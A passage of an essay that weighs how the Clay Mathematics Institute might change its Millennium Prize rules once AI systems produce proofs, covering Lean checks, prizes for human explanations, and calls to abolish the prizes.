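The easiest change to defend seems to be letting computer checks replace the referees' verification of each step. The institute could require a published statement, only standard axioms and several independent checkers. It would still require general acceptance before paying anyone, so it could keep its concern for understanding. It may not need new rules to give a Lean check some weight, because section 7 allows it to consider any factor that indicates consensus.

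Others would like the money to reward human work, such as the earlier research by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa that theHigherGeometer had in mind. One could make a similar case for people who explain a proof, such as Lei and Ren. If AI systems can produce proofs for the price of computing time, readable explanations become scarcer than proofs, and a prize could encourage people to write more explanations.

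But the prize is for solving a problem, not for explaining someone else's solution. In 2010 the institute gave no share of the Poincaré prize to the mathematicians who spent years writing out Perelman's proof. AI systems may also learn to write good explanations, and a prize for exposition would then soon raise the same questions about who deserves it. The institute's website lists two awards that are better suited to this purpose, the Dissemination Award and the Clay Research Award. The institute noted in September that some recent breakthroughs around Navier-Stokes had received the Clay Research Award. It could honour Lei and Ren or the earlier researchers with one of these awards without deciding who solved the Millennium problem.

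People argued for abolishing the prizes before there were AI proofs. According to Wikipedia's entry on the Millennium Prize Problems, the mathematician Anatoly Vershik called the money "show business" and thought there were better ways to invest in public appreciation of mathematics. He also disliked the superficial coverage of Perelman. Several headlines about OpenAI's proof featured the million dollars even though the company did not want the money, which gives his complaint some support.

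AI gives a new reason to doubt that the prizes work as incentives. A million dollars might once have encouraged someone to spend years on a problem, although Perelman spent years on one and then refused the money. The sum means little to a company that spends several million on computing in a few days. If AI systems solve the remaining problems too, the prizes will also no longer draw attention to questions that people cannot yet answer.

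Abolishing the prizes now would be unfair to anyone who has already met some of the conditions. Section 3(a) probably allows it, but people would suspect the institute of changing the rules to avoid an awkward decision. It would be fairer to finish evaluating Navier-Stokes and Riemann under rules close to the present ones and consider the four problems still listed as "Unsolved" separately. For those four, the institute could keep the prize, also require the solver to explain the proof, or put the money into research fellowships like the one it created after Perelman refused his prize.
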